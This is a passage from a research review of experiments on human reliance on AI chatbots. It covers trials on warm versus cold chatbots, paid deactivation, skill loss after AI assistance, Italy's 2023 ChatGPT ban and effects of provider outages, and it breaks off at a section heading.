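The 16% effect depended on the surveys, which walked people through setting limits that matched the use they said they wanted. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Acland and Chow (2025), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, offered voluntary limits to players of an online game, and take-up was much lower, at about 25%.

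Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to this result in a policy brief, *Digital addiction*. They say that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for about a third of social media use, and that many people are addicted. They put more weight on the differences between people. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. This variation is one reason the economists prefer tools that people can choose for themselves to uniform restrictions.

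The brief puts the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year in the United States. It compares this with estimates that a single platform provides from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. People can overuse a product and still be better off with it, like the present-biased user in the earlier example.

Allcott and colleagues also note that short video feeds have spread since 2020. They suspect that self-control problems are larger among young people, which is plausible, but as they point out, all their participants were 18 or older.

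### Liking and wanting

Allcott and colleagues infer self-control problems from people's choices. Psychologists also ask whether people enjoy what they are drawn to. They distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two normally rise and fall together, but sometimes a person keeps wanting something she likes less and less.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials, with 3,534 UK adults in total, that tested whether friendly chatbots can have this effect. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

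Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a model's friendliness by degrees, so they used Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download and alter. The model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. The researchers used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one reserved, to find another list, called a steering vector, that pushes the model toward friendly replies. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers makes it joke, express emotions, talk about itself and claim experiences it has not had. Subtracting it makes the model cold and formal. The researchers could weaken either effect by using a fraction of the vector.

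Written instructions could also make a chatbot friendly, but a user can undo them by asking it to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, the friendliness of chatbots that relied on instructions changed by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while that of the steered model changed by less than a quarter of a point.

The researchers randomly assigned participants in both trials to one of five versions of the chatbot, from fully cold to fully warm. They also randomized whether people would discuss their own feelings or UK politics, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. They did not randomize who went into which trial, so comparisons between one session and a month of use are weaker evidence than comparisons within the month-long trial.

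### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones, narrowing the gap to 4 points. People found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout. A company that trains its chatbot on people's ratings of single conversations may therefore make it friendlier than users will want a month later.

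The version with warmth at half strength was the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while the fully warm version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored closest to the half-strength version.

To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they were that their conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across the trial, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it could be a reaction to the ending rather than a steadily growing attachment. Participants also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, especially by the warm versions.

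People who had talked with a warm version were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no such effect a month later. The increase is the trial's closest evidence of habit in the economic sense, although people may not act on their stated intentions.

One measure did require participants to give up time. At the end, they could leave or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of use as after one session. But people who had talked with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people who had talked with cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

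Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

In the study, 23.0% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure covers every version of the chatbot, including the cold ones, and counts any rise or fall, however small. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The 23.0% therefore does not show that some separate process made them diverge.

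The comparison between warm and cold versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned these at random. The reported odds imply that about 25% of people with warm versions and 21% of people with cold ones ended up in this group, or one extra case for every 23 people who talk with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The statistical test looked only for an increase, and a test for a change in either direction would put the result right at the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is stronger for people who discussed their feelings with a warm version. There was one extra case for every 11 of them, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold version.

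Kirk and colleagues describe these people as showing signals of dependency formation. That is a reasonable description of an early sign, but the evidence falls well short of showing addiction, since the researchers paid people to talk with the chatbot and did not ask whether anyone had tried to stop and failed. The pattern would not prove that people had made a mistake either, because in Becker and Murphy's model someone who foresaw all the consequences could also end up wanting a harmful good more and enjoying it less.

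Talking to a warm chatbot for a month did not measurably improve users' health compared with talking to a cold one. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a small effect. Social health did not differ significantly either. Warm versions did improve mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month.

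It is harder to say whether talking with a chatbot helps at all, because everyone in the month-long trial did so. People who discussed their feelings for a month ended up in about the same emotional health as people who had a single session, and people who discussed politics for a month ended up somewhat better. Since people were not randomly divided between the two trials, other differences could explain this. Within the month-long trial, where topics were assigned at random, people who discussed their feelings finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that a general-purpose chatbot will make people feel better over time, but the difference is small.

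### Random assignment and heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

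In the clearest randomized result, people assigned to the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The more engaging design increased use by about 40% relative to text, though from a very low base.

The results for well-being are less certain. Fang and colleagues report that people in both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people in the text group. People who discussed personal topics ended the month slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

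These comparisons adjust for the time each person spent with the chatbot, which the voices themselves increased. The adjustment in effect compares voice users with text users who talked for just as long, and those text users are likely to be unusually keen. This brings back some of the differences between people that random assignment had removed. The paper's October 2025 revision reports no main effects of the assigned conditions.

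The trial is better known for its results on heavy use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and reported more dependence and more problematic use, even after adjusting for their scores near the start. But participants chose how much time to spend, so these results are only correlations, even though the trial randomly assigned other conditions. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably feel lonelier and might also talk with the chatbot more, whatever effect the chatbot had on her.

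The trial also included few heavy users. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the researchers required, and this hardly changed over the month. Scores for problematic use started close to the lowest possible. Such a trial provides little evidence about people who talk with a companion chatbot for hours.

Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot either. Average loneliness and socializing both fell over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could have caused both declines. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, have registered a trial with a control group. It assigns some people to have daily personal conversations with AI for 28 days and others to carry on as usual.

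### Paying people to stop

Kirk, Fang and their colleagues studied the effects of giving people a chatbot. Taking chatbots away from people who already use them is closer to the social media experiment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. They paid a randomly chosen half $80 to avoid AI assistants for two weeks, and the other half $5.71 to avoid them for a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

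If AI use is a habit, people who stop for two weeks should use it less afterward. Two weeks after the trial, participants who had stopped for longer reported spending considerably less time with AI than the comparison group. But the usage records that 326 participants shared show no significant difference in messages, sessions or time.

The records are more trustworthy than people's memories, particularly when those people had just been paid to use AI less. Still, the records do not rule out a habit. The margin of error for time spent on ChatGPT was many times larger than the estimated difference, so the trial could easily have missed an effect like the one for social media, where about a third of the reduction in use lasted into the next three weeks.

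Two weeks without AI also reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, and people met others in person more often. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer but did not vary with daily minutes of use. This suggests that a person's history with AI can matter more than their current use, as the idea of a consumption stock implies. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

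The reduction in loneliness is somewhat uncertain because more of the one-day group dropped out. Of the people who stopped for two weeks, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably because the two-week group had more money at stake. If loneliness was changing differently among the people who dropped out, the comparison would be biased. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for observable differences.

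Working hours did not change significantly. The trial did not measure how much people got done in those hours, so it cannot show that AI was easy to do without at work. It also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, the people most likely to depend on it.

### Limits and forecasts for AI

No published trial seems to have let people choose their own limits on AI and recorded how their use changed. The University of Calgary has been recruiting for a study with a partly similar design, *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*. Participants first face a block on AI that they can bypass, then one that they cannot. Comparing the two phases might show how often people give in, but the researchers set the blocks, so taking part is not evidence that anyone wants a limit.

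Some students' comments hint at problems with self-control over AI. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) studied programming courses where students set their own rules for using AI, and one student suggested adding a screen-time limit. The computing students interviewed for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) often said they did not want to use AI but felt powerless to avoid it. They described a loss of control rather than enjoyment, which sounds like wanting without liking.

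However, many of these students also felt that AI was their only way to keep up with their work, which is a different problem from temptation. A limit would leave students who use AI because of a heavy workload worse off unless the workload also fell, but students who use it because starting an essay is unpleasant might welcome one. Researchers could distinguish the two groups in a trial of limits by checking who keeps the limit on as a deadline approaches.

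Evidence on forecasts is also thin. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) finds that people underestimate the rate of AI use on simple tasks. This is consistent with naivete but doesn't establish it, because someone can misjudge how often people in general turn to AI and still predict her own use correctly. A test of naivete needs to follow the same people over time, which the paper recommends for later work. The study also found signs that using AI leads to more use, but it measured this immediately after people had used AI, and the paper notes that inertia could explain it.

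### Why the 31 percent does not carry over to AI

The table sets the chatbot trials against the parts of the social media experiment that produced the estimate.

| Part of the design | Social media | Kirk and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for each hour cut | Yes | No | No | No, a single payment for stopping |
| Records of freely chosen use afterward | Yes | No, only stated intentions | No | Yes, from about half of participants |
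| Test of whether people cut down in advance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limits that people set themselves | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rewarded forecasts of own use | Yes | No | No | No |

Unlike the social media experiment, the study by Kirk and colleagues measured how much pleasure people took in each conversation. But it required them to talk with the chatbot every weekday, so it could not measure how often they would have chosen to. The results therefore show how people's feelings about a chatbot change with use, but not how much they overuse it.

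The 31% comes from the effect of limits and the amount of use that carries over through habit, and neither is known for AI. Suppose limits reduced AI use by the same percentage as they initially reduced social media use. If AI use formed no habit, self-control problems would account for about 16% of it. If each extra minute led directly to 0.25 further minutes, half as many as for social media, the share would be 21%. If it led to 0.75, the share would be 64%.

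There is little reason to expect limits to have the same effect on chatbot use, either. In the social media study, the average participant wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook but did not want to change how much they used email, news or maps. Much AI use is more like email and maps. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Companion apps may be more like Facebook, but nobody has offered their users limits in a trial either.

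Minutes are also a poor measure of overuse when people are tempted to avoid effort. Someone who cannot stop scrolling loses time, so her screen time captures most of the problem. A student who means to write his own essay but gives in and has a chatbot write it needs only a couple of minutes. A daily limit of 20 minutes would not stop him, and counting minutes would show almost no overuse. To estimate self-control problems in this kind of use, a trial would have to let people set limits on the tasks they hand over and pay them to do those tasks themselves.

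## Experiments on skill and persistence after AI is taken away

Models of skill loss assume that people who hand work to AI get worse at doing it alone. Researchers can test this by giving AI to a randomly chosen group, taking it away, and testing everyone unaided. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did this with fractions and reading, and *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) did it with programming. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied school mathematics. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) and *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied university students.

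| Trial | People tested | Task and kind of AI | Delay before unaided test | Effect of AI access on unaided score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first trial | 305 US adults | 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 | None | −17 |
| Liu and colleagues, second trial | 585 US adults | 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 | None | −6 |
| Liu and colleagues, third trial | 168 US adults | 5 reading questions with GPT-5 | None | −13 |
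| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Two coding tasks with a GPT-4o assistant | None | −15 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students | Math practice with a plain GPT-4 chatbot or a GPT-4 tutor | None | −5.4 (chatbot), −0.4 (tutor) |
| Barcaui | 85 Brazilian undergraduates | Two weeks preparing a talk with ChatGPT | 45 days | −11 |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | 35 minutes of study and essay writing with any AI tool | None, then one week | +7.2, then +3.9 |

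The tests differ, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable. The results for the tutor and the one-week test are not statistically significant. Skill erosion, in the strict sense, means losing a skill one had, but a lower score can also mean that people never learned the skill or that they stopped trying.

### Skills that people never learned

Most of these trials study novices. The risk for them is that they never become skilled, as The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes.

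Shen and Tamkin ran a trial with programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a 27-point quiz about the ideas they had just used, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average than the group without AI. That is 15% of the total, though the paper gives 17%. The gap was widest for debugging, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly sooner.

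The Turkish students practiced for part of a 90-minute class and then took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The plain chatbot raised practice scores from 28% to 42% but lowered exam scores from 32% to 27%. Both scores counted toward students' grades. If the two scores had counted equally, using the chatbot would have raised the average grade, even though students learned less.

The students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Like the unaware user in the earlier example, they might benefit more from accurate feedback on what they can do without AI than from help with self-control.

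Knowledge gained with AI may also fade faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students tried to recall a line of code they had submitted. Right after the session, 4% of those who had worked without AI could not recall any line, compared with 24% of those who had used it. At a later quiz, the share was still 4% for those who had worked without AI but had risen to 41% for those who had used it. However, code is harder to remember for someone who pasted it in, so the gap may reflect who wrote the code more than what the students understood.

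### Skills that people already had

Most of the adults in Liu and colleagues' trials already knew how to read and to work with fractions, so these trials come closest to measuring the loss of an existing skill. But each session took only about 15 minutes. In Caosun and Aral's example, unused skill fades by 30% a year. At that rate, 15 minutes of delegation would erase less than 0.001% of a person's skill, so something else must have lowered the scores. The comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems alone, seeing the correct answer after each mistake, so they were better practiced. They may also have been trying harder.

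The first trial probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three without knowing any fractions. This excluded 3% of the AI group and 26% of the comparison group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened everyone with an unaided pretest, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

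Experienced workers may even learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite work by Autor and others in which senior patent lawyers did better without AI after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. A direct test of skill loss would need to take people with an established skill, randomly assign half of them to delegate it to AI for months, and then test everyone without AI. None of these trials did this. The evidence on doctors comes from clinic records rather than a trial.

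### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues let people skip any problem. After AI was taken away, the AI group skipped 20% of problems in the first trial, and the comparison group skipped 11%. In the second trial, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that was not significant. In the reading trial, where answers given in under five seconds also counted as skips, the rates were 8% and 1%.

Skipping accounts for at most about half of the score gap between the AI group and the comparison group. If the AI group had solved every extra problem it skipped, the gap would have narrowed from 17 points to 8 in the first trial, from 6 to 3 in the second and from 13 to 6 in the third. In the second trial, the AI group solved 79% of the problems it attempted and the comparison group solved 83%.

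Pay did not depend on correct answers, and the researchers told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty. Skipping therefore measures how much effort people make when nothing is at stake. A student taking an exam might feel the same reluctance but keep working because the grade matters.

Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to be quick, which makes working alone feel harder. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, by contrast, temptation makes effort harder only while AI is available, and here it had already been removed. Some people may simply have been annoyed that the AI disappeared without warning. The comparison group in the second trial also lost a sidebar, but this was a much smaller loss because it contained only three worked solutions they had already seen.

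### A trial in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of that half did. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. A week later they returned and, again without AI, took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, which they had not been told about.

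In the paper's October revision, AI access raised scores on the first test by 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance, and graders rated the AI group's unaided essays slightly higher. Measured in percentage points, 54% of the original test gain remained. The July version reported a first gain of 0.27 standard deviations, 76% of which persisted. The revision barely changes the immediate result but makes the lasting benefit look less certain.

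Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded students who admitted cheating, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating does not explain the later scores.

Other studies have also found gains. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 of them, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. But many trials in this field use AI that the researchers adapted for teaching, so this average may overstate the gain from ordinary chatbots.

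Middlebury students who had not been given AI thought it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points. Those who had been given it estimated a gain of 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Experience seems to have corrected students' expectations there, although it did not in the Turkish classrooms.

### Delegating the work or asking for an explanation

Much of the disagreement between trials may come from what people asked AI to do. In the second fractions trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used AI to get answers. They later solved 65% of problems without it, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the comparison group. Programmers who relied on the assistant to write or debug their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who asked for explanations or only conceptual questions averaged 65% or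 more.

At Middlebury, students who had AI do the writing submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the comparison group's. A week later, their unaided essays were slightly worse. But the researchers counted only 9% of AI users, about seven students, as having AI do the writing. In the July version, the figure was 32%, so the result depends heavily on how they sorted the conversations.

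People in these groups also chose how to use AI, and the fractions trial shows that this self-selection can have a large effect on the results. The 12% of the AI group who said they had not used it solved 89% of problems, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group. Hardly any of them had sent the assistant a message, so AI cannot have taught them much. They were probably more motivated or better at fractions, though the pretest found no significant difference between the groups. The gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints was about as large and could have the same cause.

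*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) sorts trials by what the researchers randomized. Some randomized access to AI and others randomized the type of AI, but none randomized how much of the thinking people did themselves. Delegating thinking to AI is therefore a plausible cause of the harm, but not an established one.

### The design of the tutor

Trials that randomly assign different versions of the same AI give stronger evidence. In the Turkish trial, one version was a tutor instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. It raised practice scores by 127%, compared with 48% for the plain chatbot. The plain chatbot lowered exam scores, but students who had used the tutor scored almost the same as those who had practised without AI.

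The tutor also had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, while the plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students did worse with the chatbot mainly because they used it as a crutch, not because its errors misled them. They compared problems on which it erred more and less often, and looked at how students used it.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered some learners toward using AI for help rather than answers. This raised later test scores in four of the experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, but not in the other two. Learners can also use AI while doing the whole task themselves. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and others in which 968 people practiced empathic conversation while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation.

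How much skill people lose therefore depends on which AI product they use as well as how much they use it. In the models, an hour with a chatbot that gives answers adds to the stock of lost skill, but an hour with one that gives hints may not.

### What the test measures

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments on learning to program, which found no overall effect of AI access. Further analysis suggested that students who had AI do their exercises covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked it for explanations understood more without covering more. Which group scored higher would therefore depend on whether the test measured breadth or depth.

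The results probably also depend on how closely the test matches the work delegated to AI. In the fractions and Turkish trials, AI could do exactly what the test later required. At Middlebury, AI mainly took over writing, while the test covered facts and concepts. Students with AI spent about 5% less of their time on writing activities and about 4% more on reading and searching. They may have done better on the test because AI relieved them of work that the test did not cover. The higher ratings for their later essays count somewhat against this explanation, although that difference was also not statistically significant.

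### Time saved and time elapsed

At Middlebury, both groups spent about the same time learning. Barcaui's students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on an AI topic and could work as long as they liked. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, and the others 5.8. Adjusting for study time narrowed the gap between the groups from 11 percentage points to 6.5. But ChatGPT probably caused much of the difference in study time, so the adjusted figure leaves out part of its effect.

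Letting participants stop early is more realistic than fixing the study period, because people outside a laboratory can stop early too. It also makes the effect on welfare harder to judge, since a student who learned a little less but gained 2.6 hours for something else may have made a reasonable trade.

Barcaui's trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics. There was no test right after the talks, so it is unclear whether the AI group learned less or forgot more.

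The difference in delays does not explain why Barcaui found harm and Contractor and Reyes found a benefit. If the Middlebury gain kept fading as fast as it did in the first week, about 2% of it would be left after 45 days. The two groups would then score about the same, but Barcaui's AI group scored 11 points lower. The rate of fading is very uncertain, since the two Middlebury results are not statistically distinguishable.

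Length of exposure is another possible explanation. The fractions trials lasted about 15 minutes, while the Turkish trial spread four sessions over a semester. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that effects did not differ significantly by length of intervention or kind of test. This is some evidence against both explanations, but the studies it pooled differ in many other ways, which could easily hide a real difference.

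Longer trials are hard to run once students rely on AI. Benedek and Sziklai (2025), in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, banned a randomly chosen half of a university class in Budapest from using AI in classes and exams for a semester. They promised to add points to the lower-scoring group's marks until the averages matched. Students still complained to the media and then to Hungary's state secretary for higher education, and the researchers had to merge the two groups for the final exam. Benedek and Sziklai conclude that AI has become indispensable to students. The protests show that students expected to be worse off without it, but anyone might object to a rule that seemed to put their grade at risk.

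### How fast skill returns

These trials do not show how quickly people recover, because none of them let the AI group practice without AI for a while and then tested it again. The harm would be trivial if a few unaided problems were enough to close the gap on fractions, but serious if a programmer who delegated her first year of work needed another year to catch up. In the models described earlier, the assumed time to regain half of a lost skill ranges from a few weeks to more than two years.

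A trial could measure recovery by having part of the AI group return to unaided work and testing those participants every week. It would need to measure recovery separately for novices and experts.

### Whether lower skill raises demand for AI

A trial that ends with an unaided test can show that people became less able to manage without AI, but not that they formed a habit, which would lead them to choose to use more of it. Liu and colleagues propose that each delegated task makes it more tempting to delegate the next, but they did not test this because participants never got the AI back.

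In Caosun and Aral's model, lower skill raises demand for AI only if skill adds less to AI-assisted work than to unaided work. The Turkish trial weakly suggests that this condition holds, because students' practice scores varied less, relative to the average, with AI than without it. However, this measure can fall just because the average rises, even if the gaps between students stay the same.

Two experiments include part of a better test of whether past AI use raises demand for it. In one, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants in the comparison group could see a tutorial and try the AI assistant after finishing their work, and 62% were interested. A full test would also have made this offer to people who had already used the assistant and recorded how much they then used it.

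*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. In a later phase without AI, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People chose whether to ask, so the difference may only reflect weaker solvers asking more often. Adding a final phase in which everyone could buy help at the same price would test for habit. If people who had earlier faced a low price bought more help in that phase, their past use would have raised their present use.

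Shen and Tamkin found strong demand for AI, though they weren't studying it. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After explicit warnings, about 25% still did. But these were crowd workers, who have good reason to use AI if they want to finish quickly, whether or not they have a habit.

After weeks of using AI, people may rely on it more because they have lost skill at the task or because they have become more fluent with AI. To separate these causes, researchers could give two groups the same amount of AI use and have only one also practice the task without AI. If the group without practice later delegated more, lost skill would be the likely reason.

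## What bans, outages, clinic records and surveys show

Most of the trials described so far gave people AI for minutes or weeks before taking it away. Outside the laboratory, people have lost AI after months or years of use, because a government banned it, a provider's servers failed or a clinic switched it off. Their habits formed naturally, but nobody chose at random who would lose access, and researchers can easily mistake a drop in output for evidence of dependence.

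### Missing a tool and missing a habit

Suppose a programmer finished 10 tasks a week before she had AI and finishes 13 with it. If the AI disappears and she goes back to 10, she loses 3 tasks a week, as she might with any useful tool. If she finishes only 8, she loses 5, and the extra 2 are due to dependence, because she now does worse without AI than she did before she adopted it. To separate these losses, researchers need to know how many tasks she finished before she adopted AI, as well as how many she finished just before and during an outage.

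In the addiction models, withdrawal is a drop in well-being that comes from the stock of past use. It should be worst just after a person stops and ease as the stock fades. Output may also drop and then recover as rusty skills return, so recovery alone does not show whether a person went through withdrawal or just lost a useful tool. One way to tell these apart is to ask when the person misses AI. A programmer who misses her assistant only when she has code to write is missing a tool, while someone who longs for a companion app during dinner with friends is closer to withdrawal.

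### Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban in late April. Economists used the ban to study software developers, because the code-hosting site GitHub keeps a public record of what its users do and when.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure refers to the chance that a developer published a new release of a program on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among users who listed an employer or other organization. Total activity did not change measurably. The main results include 16 estimates, covering four measures,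 two groups of users and two periods. Only this one is significant at the usual 5% level, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. ChatGPT was four months old, and the sample included developers who had never used it. For releases to fall by half, at least half would have had to come from ChatGPT users who then stopped publishing altogether.

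A year later, the economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which found that losing ChatGPT had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, although over a slightly longer period they resolved fewer of the bug reports and requests on their projects. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been wasting these developers' time. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

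Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found more favorable effects of ChatGPT. They estimate that access raised developers' productivity by 6.4%, their knowledge sharing by 9.6% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. They inferred the productivity and language effects from declines when the ban began, and the knowledge-sharing effect from a rise when it ended.

| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period after the ban began | Effect of losing ChatGPT on output |
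|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two business days | −50% in releases, affiliated users only |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Two business days | None for experienced users, +10% for less experienced |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Four weeks, plus four after the ban | −6.4%, with novices losing most |

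The two later studies differ on whether beginners gained or lost, perhaps because they covered periods of different lengths. A beginner who no longer has to struggle with bad code gets more done immediately, while the lack of help with her next project shows up weeks later. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge work that moves through design, coding, testing and feedback. This is a fair point, but four weeks also leave more time for unrelated events to affect Italy and the comparison countries differently. The studies also measured output differently. The 2024 paper mainly measured whether a developer did anything productive on a given day, while *Beyond Code* combined new projects, changes to code and proposals for changes.

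Not everyone in Italy lost access, either. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity tool Tor both rose after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues found that these workarounds made little difference to their results. A bigger problem in interpreting the 6.4% is that nobody knows how many of the developers used ChatGPT. If a fifth did and the ban didn't affect the rest, users' output fell by about a third.

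The Italian studies are weak evidence about dependence today. In April 2023, nobody had used ChatGPT for more than about four months, so stocks of past use were small, and every developer could remember working without it. AI has since become far better at programming. A ban today would probably disrupt developers' work much more, but partly because they would lose a better tool. To measure dependence, researchers would need to know how well the same people worked before they had AI, which the Italian studies do not show.

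### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Outages now affect many more people. Users filed 314,996 problem reports about Anthropic's Claude in the first quarter of 2026, after almost none in early 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. The increase reflects user growth as well as failures.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers and uses it to study traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. These traders write programs that look for profitable trades, such as buying a currency on one exchange and selling it for more on another. The blockchain records the release of new programs and the trades existing ones make.

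On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 92%. It was 66% two days later and 123% on the third day, though that rebound was not statistically significant. Programs already in operation traded as usual. The same traders kept releasing other kinds of software at about the normal rate, so a general internet problem is an unlikely explanation. Blockchain records do not show which traders use AI. On a second blockchain, Base, releases fell by some measures but not by others.

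A trader who can write code well by hand may still wait if she expects her AI assistant back by evening. A short outage therefore shows how many people would rather wait, which may be far more than the number who could not work without it. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so traders had not made up all the lost work by then, but the margin of error puts the drop anywhere from almost nothing to 31%.

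Past use can also make an outage easier to bear. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and others on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. They kept their faster pace during outages, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. In the programmer's example, this would be like going from 10 tasks to 13 with the assistant and staying near 13 when it failed. Customers tend to ask the same questions, so an agent can remember a good answer, whereas a new trading program needs new code.

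Emotional reactions to outages are harder to study. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of the December 2024 ChatGPT outage, describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance. But people who barely noticed the outage had little reason to post about it.

### Four days without language models

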